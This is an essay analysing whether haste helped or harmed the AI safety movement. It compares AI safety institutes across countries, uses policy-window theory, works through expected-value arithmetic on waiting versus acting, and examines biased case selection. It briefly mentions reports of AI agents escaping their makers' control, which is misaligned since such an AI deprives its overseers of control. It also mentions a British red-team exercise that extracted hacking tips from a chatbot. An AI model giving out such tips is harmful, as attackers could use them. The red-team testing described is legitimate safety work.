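People who decide quickly also need a way to recover from being wrong. They can have a second option ready, as Zap and the Vaccine Taskforce did, or enough resources to repair a mistake, as Shepherd and colleagues suggest. Good records also help, because they let others find an error or a conflict of interest later. Keeping records takes some time, but far less than holding an open competition.

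These lessons apply more readily to a public body that buys or tests things than to an advocacy group. A company learns from its sales whether a decision was good, and Eisenhardt thought that fast firms did better partly because they made more decisions and learned from them. A testing team also finds out fairly soon whether its tests work. Campaigners may wait years to learn whether a public warning helped, or never find out, so they learn less from acting quickly.

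Studies of firms also measure success by the firm's own growth and profit. A company can gain by moving before its rivals while making everyone else worse off, and critics say this happened when people worried about AI founded AI companies. Evidence that faster companies grow or profit more would not answer that criticism. For a government or a campaign, the nearest equivalent to beating a rival is acting before a policy window closes, which none of the business studies measured.

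In several of the laboratory studies, the experimenters assigned time limits at random, so they can conclude that the pressure caused the errors, which researchers studying firms cannot do. But most of the laboratory subjects were students working alone for less than an hour, on problems with right answers and no penalty for taking longer. A team has colleagues who can catch mistakes, and a government that waits may lose its chance to act. The experiments therefore give some support to the critics' view that feeling short of time makes people think less well, but they cannot show whether the effect changes when the feeling lasts for twenty years.

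## Did speed cause the successes?

Acting quickly let people use political attention before it faded, but it does not explain why Britain's AI institute has done better than similar bodies elsewhere. The United States announced an institute the day before Britain opened its own, and Canada went from promising money to founding one almost as fast as Britain had. Both have much smaller budgets than Britain's. Money and continued support from heads of government seem to have mattered more than speed.

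### Other explanations for the good outcomes

Preparation is the most important alternative to speed as an explanation for the successes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that developed in Oxford, has studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI since 2016 and trains people for jobs in the field. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), people who finished its fellowship that year went on to work for Britain's technology department, the EU and the US Department of Commerce. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, had earlier been on loan to the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung, an early leader of GovAI, joined the British institute in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer.

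But GovAI had existed for seven years before any government founded an AI safety institute, so a supply of trained people was not enough to produce one. Much of the supply also arrived after governments had begun hiring. Applications to GovAI's main fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. Other governments could also draw on GovAI's expertise. Its staff helped draft the EU's code of practice and sent NIST three sets of advice, though they spent less time on American policy than on British or European policy. Still, having such a group an hour from London probably gave Britain a modest advantage.

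Public attention after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 best explains the timing. But it reached every rich country at about the same time, so it cannot explain why their institutes turned out so differently.

Rishi Sunak's backing might explain the successes. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits much of the Taskforce's early momentum to the promises of model access that he obtained. His party was far behind in the polls and he had to hold an election by January 2025, so he would have had to finish before then whether he wanted a legacy or was frightened of AI.

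Britain also had money and able people, but both depended partly on Sunak. His government provided the budget, and he gave the team's leaders direct access to him.

### Policy windows

A well-known theory of politics combines preparation and speed, which look like rival explanations. The political scientist John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why governments suddenly act on ideas they have ignored for years.

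Kingdon argued that three processes run at the same time and mostly separately. Problems gain and lose attention, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists develop proposals, usually long before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes through elections, new appointments and shifts in the public mood. When a problem becomes pressing or a new leader arrives, a policy window opens, and for a while politicians are willing to consider proposals they would normally dismiss. Somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect a proposal to the problem and to what politicians want.

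A policy window may close because politicians decide they have dealt with the problem, or because they fail once and lose interest. Another crisis may displace the problem, or the people who cared about it may leave office. There is seldom time to develop a good proposal after a window opens, so advocates need to have one ready. In Kingdon's account, preparation lets advocates act fast, and whether their proposal gets used depends on how fast they act.

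Britain in 2023 fits this well. ChatGPT and the public warnings made AI a pressing problem, outside groups already knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, and the prime minister was interested. The 2025 fight over state AI laws fits too. The Institute for Law & AI found the flaw in the Senate's compromise within hours because its lawyers already knew the subject.

The theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything in hindsight, since any proposal that passed must have had an open window, so predictions are a harder test. In July 2026 Charlie Bullock, one of the lawyers who found that flaw, told Transformer in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that long quiet periods tend to end in "short spurts" of lawmaking. He thought a frightening incident might suddenly make politicians want to strengthen America's AI testing centre. Reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control multiplied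 over the following months. Yet in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found that the centre had the same small budget and no permanent head. The public was alarmed and a bill was waiting in Congress, but the president had not taken up the cause. This fits Kingdon's theory, which requires all three processes to line up, but it also shows how hard it is to predict when they will.

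### Institutes in five places

If speed caused Britain's success, other governments that moved quickly should have done about as well, and slower ones worse.

| Body | How it began | Staff and money | Access to models | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Opened November 2023, 192 days after ministers announced the money | More than 100 technical experts; roughly $80 million a year | Early access by agreement with companies | Renamed once; larger than ever |
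| US institute | Announced November 2023; leaders named about three months later | Less than a third of Britain's staff; $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with companies | Renamed twice; no permanent head |
| EU AI Office | Opened early 2024, after three years of work on the AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up | Legal powers to inspect | Gained its main powers in August 2026 |
| Japan's institute | Founded February 2024 | Budget unclear | No regulatory powers | Active in the international network in 2025 |
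| Canada's institute | Founded November 2024, about seven months after ministers promised the money | C$50 million over five years | Agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company | Funding research projects in 2025 |

Canada is the most useful comparison because it turned a promise of money into an institute about as quickly as Britain did, and could copy a design that Britain had to invent. But its ministers had a smaller goal, and the institute they built was quite different. The Logic reported that C$27 million, more than half the money, would go to CIFAR, a research charity, to pay for projects and help Canada's existing AI institutes hire scientists. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the work covers subjects such as deepfake detection, bias against dialects, and AI-generated evidence in court. This may be money well spent, but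 Canada's government learns little first-hand from it about the latest American models.

The American institute began as prominently as the British one. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced it on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*). Within a year the U.S. Department of Commerce had staffed it, signed agreements with leading AI companies and completed a test of one new model before its release. Britain had taken up to nine months to begin such tests, so the Americans were only a few months slower.

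The US AI Safety Institute had far less money than its UK counterpart. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the US institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding in October 2024. President Biden could create the institute without Congress, but only Congress could give it a large budget. Prime Minister Sunak did not have this problem because his party had a majority in Parliament.

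The American institute also lost its political support. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre the industry's main point of contact with the government. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. It kept its voluntary agreements and continued to test models, so Lutnick changed its stated purpose more than its daily work.

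The centre had a worse year in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, but its NIST page lists nearly the same tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

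Skilled staff have not made up for this. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who had advised the British Taskforce, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington. But the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The companies' documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several flaws that British testers found and none that American testers found. The contrast is a little unfair, because in 2025 both companies had credited the American centre with helping them fix security problems. Still, Britain can afford many more testers. The New York Times reported that one British team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then shared its findings with the company.

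A faster start might have helped the American institute somewhat. It would have been harder to weaken if it had had a larger staff and a statutory basis before January 2025. But Britain's institute also lacked a statutory basis when the government changed in July 2024, and the incoming Labour ministers kept it and let it grow. The next government's preferences seem to have mattered more than how much the founders had finished.

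Congress may yet make the American centre more secure by establishing it in law. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so, with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year, close to what Britain already spends, to do the work that the administration's own AI plan gives it.

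The EU is the clearest case of a slow success. Its AI Office had to wait for a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, and the office's powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026. According to a comparison on the website veda.ng, it can now inspect models and fine companies, while the British institute still relies on companies' consent. But British testers examined dozens of models while the EU waited. A government could get both benefits by starting a small testing team at once and passing a law later, though Britain has not yet passed one.

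Japan founded its institute three months after the Bletchley summit, but too little is known about its budget and results to say whether moving quickly helped. A founding date can also be a poor measure of how quickly a country acted. Singapore got its institute in May 2024 by giving the job to a research centre it had funded since 2022.

Five bodies are too few to separate the effects of speed, money and politics, and they are not independent cases, because the later ones copied Britain. That copying is probably the best evidence that Britain's speed mattered. Araujo and colleagues found that the process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and that seven jurisdictions had founded or designated such bodies within a year. If Britain had taken until 2025, other governments might have copied the EU's regulator instead, or might not have copied anyone.

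The institutes also formed an international network, which Raimondo launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists nine countries and the EU as members before their first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Members have since tested models together in several languages and written a shared research agenda on AI-generated content. Australia was a member from the start but only later committed funding for its own institute, which the blog hey.paris puts at A$29.9 million. The network has made it easier for governments to share methods, but it cannot give members access to a model that a company or the White House wants to withhold.

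### When is it worth waiting?

The value of hurrying depends on how soon the window for acting is likely to close. Suppose that acting now is worth 1, and that three months of extra preparation would make the same action 15% better. Each month, the window has a 10% chance of closing, after which the action is worth nothing. The chance that it stays open for three months is 0.9³, or about 73%, so waiting is worth 1.15 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.84, and acting now is better. If the chance of closing is only 1% a month, waiting is worth 1.15 × 0.99³ ≈ 1.12, and waiting is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 4.5% a month.

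In practice, windows for action rarely close at a steady rate. Sunak knew the latest date of his next election, so a month's delay in 2023 was much less risky than one a year later. The opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws could not have waited even a week. Biden's executive order on AI lasted just under 15 months, which would suggest a rate of roughly 7% a month, but one presidency is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

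The calculation changes if the action could do serious harm. Suppose acting now carries a 5% chance of a loss of 10, and acting after preparation carries a 2% chance. Acting now is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. If the window closes during the wait, no action is taken and no harm is done, so at the 10% monthly closing rate waiting is worth 0.9³ × (1.15 − 0.02 × 10) ≈ 0.69. Waiting is now better, and remains so unless the chance of closing is above about 19% a month.

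This depends on the delay making the action safer. If the chance of the loss stayed at 5%, waiting would be worth 0.47, slightly less than acting now. People who delay a risky decision therefore need to use the time to learn something that would change it.

Creating a public testing body risks a fairly small loss, because a government can close it, replace its director or rewrite its job. If the worst loss were 2 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 0.90 and waiting about 0.81. Its founders can also make many of the improvements after it opens. After starting theirs, British officials dropped their request for the companies' model weights when it proved unnecessary, and in 2024 they found a faster way to hire specialists.

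Founding an AI company is much harder to undo. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, but the company carried on without him, and its investors, discoveries and rivals would have remained even if every founder had left. If critics are right that such companies sped up a dangerous race, the possible loss is very large. Founders usually answer that somebody less careful would have built the technology anyway, so doing nothing also risks a loss. That is a serious objection to the calculation above, which gives inaction a value of zero. But it only supports founding a company at some point. To justify hurrying, founders need to show that they would have missed their chance if they had taken a few more months to think.

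Someone could therefore sensibly rush to set up a testing institute but not to found a company, while holding the same view of how much time is left. But because a public body is easier to undo, it is also vulnerable to a change of government, as the American centre was when a new administration took charge.

### Did fear or a deadline produce the speed?

Perceived urgency and a fixed deadline can both make people work fast, and Britain had both. The clearest sign of a deadline is the timing of results. Hogarth published his second progress report two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The following May, in the days before the Seoul summit, the AI Security Institute announced its first technical results, the public release of its testing software and a planned office in San Francisco. Araujo and colleagues also note that governments used both summits to announce news about their institutes.

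Hiring, by contrast, continued steadily after the Bletchley summit, and the number of researchers more than doubled between the autumn of 2023 and the following May. If the summit deadline had been the only reason to hurry, recruitment should have slowed. This does not prove that the urgency lasted, because some of these people may have accepted offers before the summit and the institute still had money to spend. But Hogarth's reasons in May did not depend on a date. He wrote that because the technology was moving so quickly, government could "only keep pace if it can ship fast and iterate". He was also advertising jobs on the same page, and a sense of momentum helps with recruitment.

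Other cases suggest that either a deadline or worry about AI's pace can be enough to make people act quickly. In 2025 the Senate's timetable forced opponents of the ban on state laws to act within days, though most of them had no particular view about how soon AI would become dangerous. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had no external deadline but wrote it quickly because they thought AI was advancing too fast, and the companies ignored them. People can also feel urgency without rushing. GovAI's director wrote in early 2025 that its work was "only becoming more urgent over time", in a report describing a year of careful growth from about 20 staff to 30.

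In Britain, the deadline came partly from urgency, because Sunak's government chose to hold the summit that autumn. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, attributed the hurry to Sunak's belief that time was limited, but an ambitious prime minister facing an election might have picked the same date even if he hadn't feared AI. Once Sunak had announced the summit, his officials had to be ready for it whatever they believed about the technology.

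## Do critics pick only failures, and defenders only successes?

Critics of urgency mostly list failures, and defenders mostly list successes. Neither list can show whether hurrying makes failure more likely, because people chose the cases by their outcomes and then looked for a common cause.

### How selection on the outcome misleads

Suppose the AI safety movement took 40 actions, 30 of them in a hurry, and that 40% of each group failed.

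| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Unhurried | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Hurried actions made up 75% of both the failures (12 of 16) and the successes (18 of 24). A critic who studies only the failures may therefore blame haste, and a defender who studies only the successes may conclude that speed works. To learn whether haste did any harm, they would have to compare the failure rates of hurried and unhurried actions, which are both 40% here.

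The critic's list of failures would make haste look bad even if haste helped. If 30% of 30 hurried actions failed and 50% of 10 unhurried ones did, there would be nine hurried failures and five unhurried ones, so nearly two-thirds of the failures would be hurried.

A list of hurried failures is weak evidence against acting fast unless we know how much of the AI safety movement's work was hurried, and nobody seems to have counted. If "hurried" means that the people involved felt short of time, the share could be close to 100%, since many members joined because they thought time was short. Almost every success and failure would then count as hurried.

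The overall failure rate matters too. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom McLean interviewed, thought most of what people in the field were doing was probably mistaken, and saw no particular reason to expect better. If he is right, a movement full of people in a hurry would make many mistakes while hurrying, even if the hurry caused none of them.

Failures to act quickly enough are also harder to notice than badly judged actions, because an open letter that nobody wrote has no date or list of signatories. Any list of the movement's mistakes probably includes too few such failures.

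### Which cases the critics use

Ngo does better than most critics, because some of the failures in *What just happened?* were very slow. Holden Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy's early funding of AI safety, first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 but did not make a grant in the area until 2015. Ngo attributes the delay to MIRI's lack of prestige. In a reply to a reader, Ngo mostly forgave the delay and objected more to Karnofsky sending most of the money to prestigious institutions once he was persuaded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. If Ngo is right, deference to prestige did harm both when Karnofsky was holding back and when he was spending freely, so his pace was not the problem.

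Ngo also mentions some successes. One is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky published online, which Ngo thinks recruited clear thinkers far better than courting famous people did. Another is Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both are examples of patience and restraint, so they provide little evidence about whether Ngo's account could also explain a fast success.

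Other critics give even less material for comparing successes with failures. Salamon explains when emergency behaviour makes sense, but illustrates it with someone trying to pay a mortgage, not with a project that went well. The cases in *Consider chilling out in 2028* are all harms. McLean asked experts about the movement's mistakes, so the answers list failures.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* is as harsh as any of these, but it says it is "frankly very silly" to assume that slower AI development would bring more care or wiser decisions. That claim is about the AI industry's pace, not the movement's, but it shows that someone can think the movement has failed badly without blaming haste.

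*Have we already lost?* comes closest to a full account, since it gives reasons for both doom and optimism. It also includes slow work that had not succeeded by 2026, such as ambitious attempts to understand how AI models work internally and a long-running mathematical programme for explaining their behaviour. But the author was asking whether the movement could still succeed, and did not sort the cases by speed.

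### What the defenders leave out

Defenders also choose their examples selectively, but they favor successes. They cite the British institute, the Bletchley summit, the 2023 statements and the campaign against the ban on state laws because people already thought these had worked, not because they were a random sample of everything the movement did quickly.

*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) contains a typical defence. Alfour works with ControlAI, a campaign group that contacts British politicians by cold email and the public through advertisements. Some people had warned the group about "downside risks" and recommended working on current issues instead. Alfour writes that they were wrong, because in just over a year the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence.

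These are impressive numbers for a year's work, but they measure support, and by December 2026 Parliament had not passed the binding rules the campaign wanted. The people who warned about downside risks presumably feared a backlash or a loss of credibility, and a count of supporters would not measure either.

Defenders seldom mention the quick projects that closed or achieved nothing, though there were several in the same period as the successes. On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the British institute opened, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board said he had not been candid with it, and people still disagree about how much AI safety had to do with the decision. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* nevertheless counts the dismissal among the battles inside OpenAI that people concerned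 about safety lost. A reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* calls it "terribly executed" and cites it as an example of incompetence among the movement's leaders.

A slower fight at the same company went better. When OpenAI wanted to become a fully for-profit business, former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups kept up the pressure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In the resulting compromise, the non-profit gave up general control of the company but kept a special right to overrule it on safety and security. This is only one pair of cases, and the outside campaigners, unlike the board, had state officials on their side, but it is a very good example for critics who argue that patience works.

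OpenAI's Superalignment team is a closer match for the British Taskforce. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, 17 days after Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, ten months later, both the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

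Hogarth's team and OpenAI's Superalignment team began in the same summer, out of similar worries and with similarly generous promises. Hogarth's team grew into a body with more than a hundred technical experts, and the Superalignment team disappeared. Speed cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Hogarth's team had its own government budget, while the Superalignment team had to compete for computing power with OpenAI's commercial products.

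At the Seoul summit, ministers quickly promised to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the promise came to nothing. People who cite the summits as a fast success tend to remember the declaration and the scientific report instead.

### Fast and slow cases together

A fairer comparison puts fast and slow actions in the same table, whatever their outcomes.

| | Good | Bad | Disputed |
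|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Britain's AI institute; the defeat of the 2025 ban on state AI laws | The dismissal of Altman; OpenAI's Superalignment team | The pause letter; the Bletchley summit; the White House commitments; Anthropic's 2023 safety policy; the founding of OpenAI |
| Slow | The EU's rules for general-purpose models; GovAI's years of training specialists | The movement's late entry into policy; Open Philanthropy's late start on AI risk; the late turn to experiments | The work on training models with human ratings; ambitious technical research |

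The best-known failure from moving slowly is the movement's late entry into policy, which three of McLean's interviewees called a mistake. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a post about this part of the interviews, McLean writes that for years most members considered government a dead end. They hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and then persuade whoever built the first human-level AI to use the solution. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments, too little faith in people's ability to coordinate, and a dislike of "consensus views".

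One reader of the post disputed even this case, replying that the movement may have been right to focus on technical work until it attracted people who were good at politics. The reader thought that the movement's early members had very little political talent, would probably have failed, and might have produced several more events as counterproductive as the conference in Puerto Rico, which the reader believes led to OpenAI.

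Members have also argued on LessWrong about how pessimistic they should have been. One wrote that the "doomers" had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT came out, and that specialists in Washington were too cautious afterwards about raising the risk of an AI takeover. But the same person thought the wave of interest in regulation had not been feasible before ChatGPT. Someone who had been generally pessimistic from about 2018 to 2021 replied that at the time they had known of no policies that seemed to help, and had distrusted colleagues who sought influential jobs without knowing what they would do in them. They now accepted that AI had alarmed people more than they had expected, but thought governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive.

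If politicians would not have listened before ChatGPT, starting late hurt the movement less than the interviewees suggest. But advocates who had started in 2016 could have used the extra time to have tested proposals and experienced staff ready for 2023, as GovAI did on a small scale. The late start therefore looks like a mistake, though an earlier start probably would not have got a law passed.

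The late turn to experiments is a similar case. The same reader who defended the early technical focus thought the movement could have done some useful experiments well before it began to favour them, around 2021. For example, the research group FAR AI found ways to defeat very strong Go-playing programs, which the reader thought someone could have done soon after a suitable program came out in 2017. Evan Hubinger, one of the interviewees, defended MIRI's theoretical approach, arguing that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

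The table has 16 entries, but too many are disputed to give a useful estimate of the failure rate. Two of the nine fast actions clearly went badly and five more are disputed, so between 22% and 78% of them failed. Of the seven slow actions, three clearly went badly and two are disputed, which gives a range of 43% to 71%. These ranges are consistent with haste halving the risk of failure or raising it by more than half.

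The founding of OpenAI belongs in the top row only if its founders acted in haste, and Ngo no longer believes haste was the main fault. It is also unclear what counts as one action. For example, sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments, which could be one entry or sixteen. The table is also drawn from cases people still talk about, so it has the same selection bias as the lists it is meant to improve on, though less of it.

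A better comparison could start from an existing list, such as every grant a large funder made in a given year. One group of judges would rate how hurried each grant was, using only documents from the time. A second group, without seeing those ratings, would judge how each project turned out. The comparison would cover only grants, not summits or companies, and the judges would still disagree about some outcomes. But it would include the dull projects that neither side remembers, which are what the present lists lack most.

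### Do the critics' replies hold up?

Critics could grant all this and answer that counting is the wrong approach, because one irreversible error can outweigh many successes. If starting a race to build dangerous AI did 50 times as much harm as a testing institute does good, even 40 such institutes would not make up for it. People also can't easily tell in advance which decision will be the harmful one. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI looked like 3% of the billion dollars donors had pledged. According to press reports that Ngo cites in *What just happened?*, only $133 million of the pledges arrived, so the grant was more than a fifth of all the charitable money the company received.

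The arithmetic is sound, but it counts against urgency only if urgency caused the error. Ngo attributes Open Philanthropy's grant to deference to prestige and a habit of thinking about small contributions. The harm is also uncertain. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and objects mainly to trusting people who achieve the opposite of what they intended. One reader argued that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, so any serious effort to draw attention to AI might have had the same result.

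The size of the loss also depends on how dangerous AI is, and even specialists change their minds about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If the harm of speeding up AI is proportional to that chance, the same mistake is about one-seventh as harmful under his new estimate. The harm might still outweigh all the benefits, but critics cannot treat that as settled.

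Acting slowly can also cause irreversible harm. If governments might have agreed on limits before AI companies became so rich and powerful, a movement that started policy work too late may have lost that chance for good.

A better version of the reply is about how plans fail. Wei Dai, a reader of Ngo's series, pointed out that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo answered that this plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve deep theoretical problems. MIRI did not solve them, so it never got as far as building anything. Dai was less sure that the plan's design deserved the credit, because he had heard that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards building such a system some time after 2016. A shortage of money and people may have helped to keep the plan harmless. Failing gracefully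 is still a useful standard for any project, fast or slow, and the British institute meets it well, since the government could have closed it if its tests had proved worthless.

Another reply, which is largely right, is that the critics describe a way judgement goes wrong and never claimed a failure rate. Salamon set out principles for telling one kind of emergency from another. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo called the remarks about urgency and power-seeking "descriptions rather than judgments". A single success does not refute such an account, because something that can distort judgement need not cause a failure every time.

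But critics also give advice that makes sense only if urgency harms people's judgement or health fairly often. Ngo suggests that a first step for many people is to "panic less about short timelines", and Salamon sees more burnout than seems useful for reducing AI risk. Neither gives figures for how common these harms are.

Critics can support their account without knowing how often fast actions fail, by looking at how people made decisions in both successes and failures. Efforts that otherwise went fairly well provide some evidence for this account. British officials asked for model weights they did not need, the Bletchley organisers set their objectives after a single round table with civil society groups, and PauseAI's first call script relied on an argument that the other side had prepared for. These look like the errors of people in a hurry. They suggest that haste impairs judgement,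 but also that people can often repair the damage or get by despite it.

Finally, critics can argue that a government body differs in kind from an AI company, so the institute's success is no evidence about whether frightened people should found companies. This objection has considerable merit, because the institute does not profit from more powerful AI and is much easier to close than a company.

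Salamon could use this reply more easily than Ngo, who thinks most attempts to govern AI are even more likely to backfire than technical research because modern politics is so adversarial. The only governance goal Ngo considers reliable enough to plan around is justified trust between the main players, such as rival companies or the United States and China. Anyone who holds this view should doubt projects like the institute, yet it has lasted three years and two changes of prime minister. This is only one case, and a backlash could still come, but Ngo can't dismiss it as irrelevant.

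If a testing institute's history is little evidence about AI companies, then the history of OpenAI and Anthropic is also little evidence about testing institutes, and critics cannot use it to warn against acting quickly in government.
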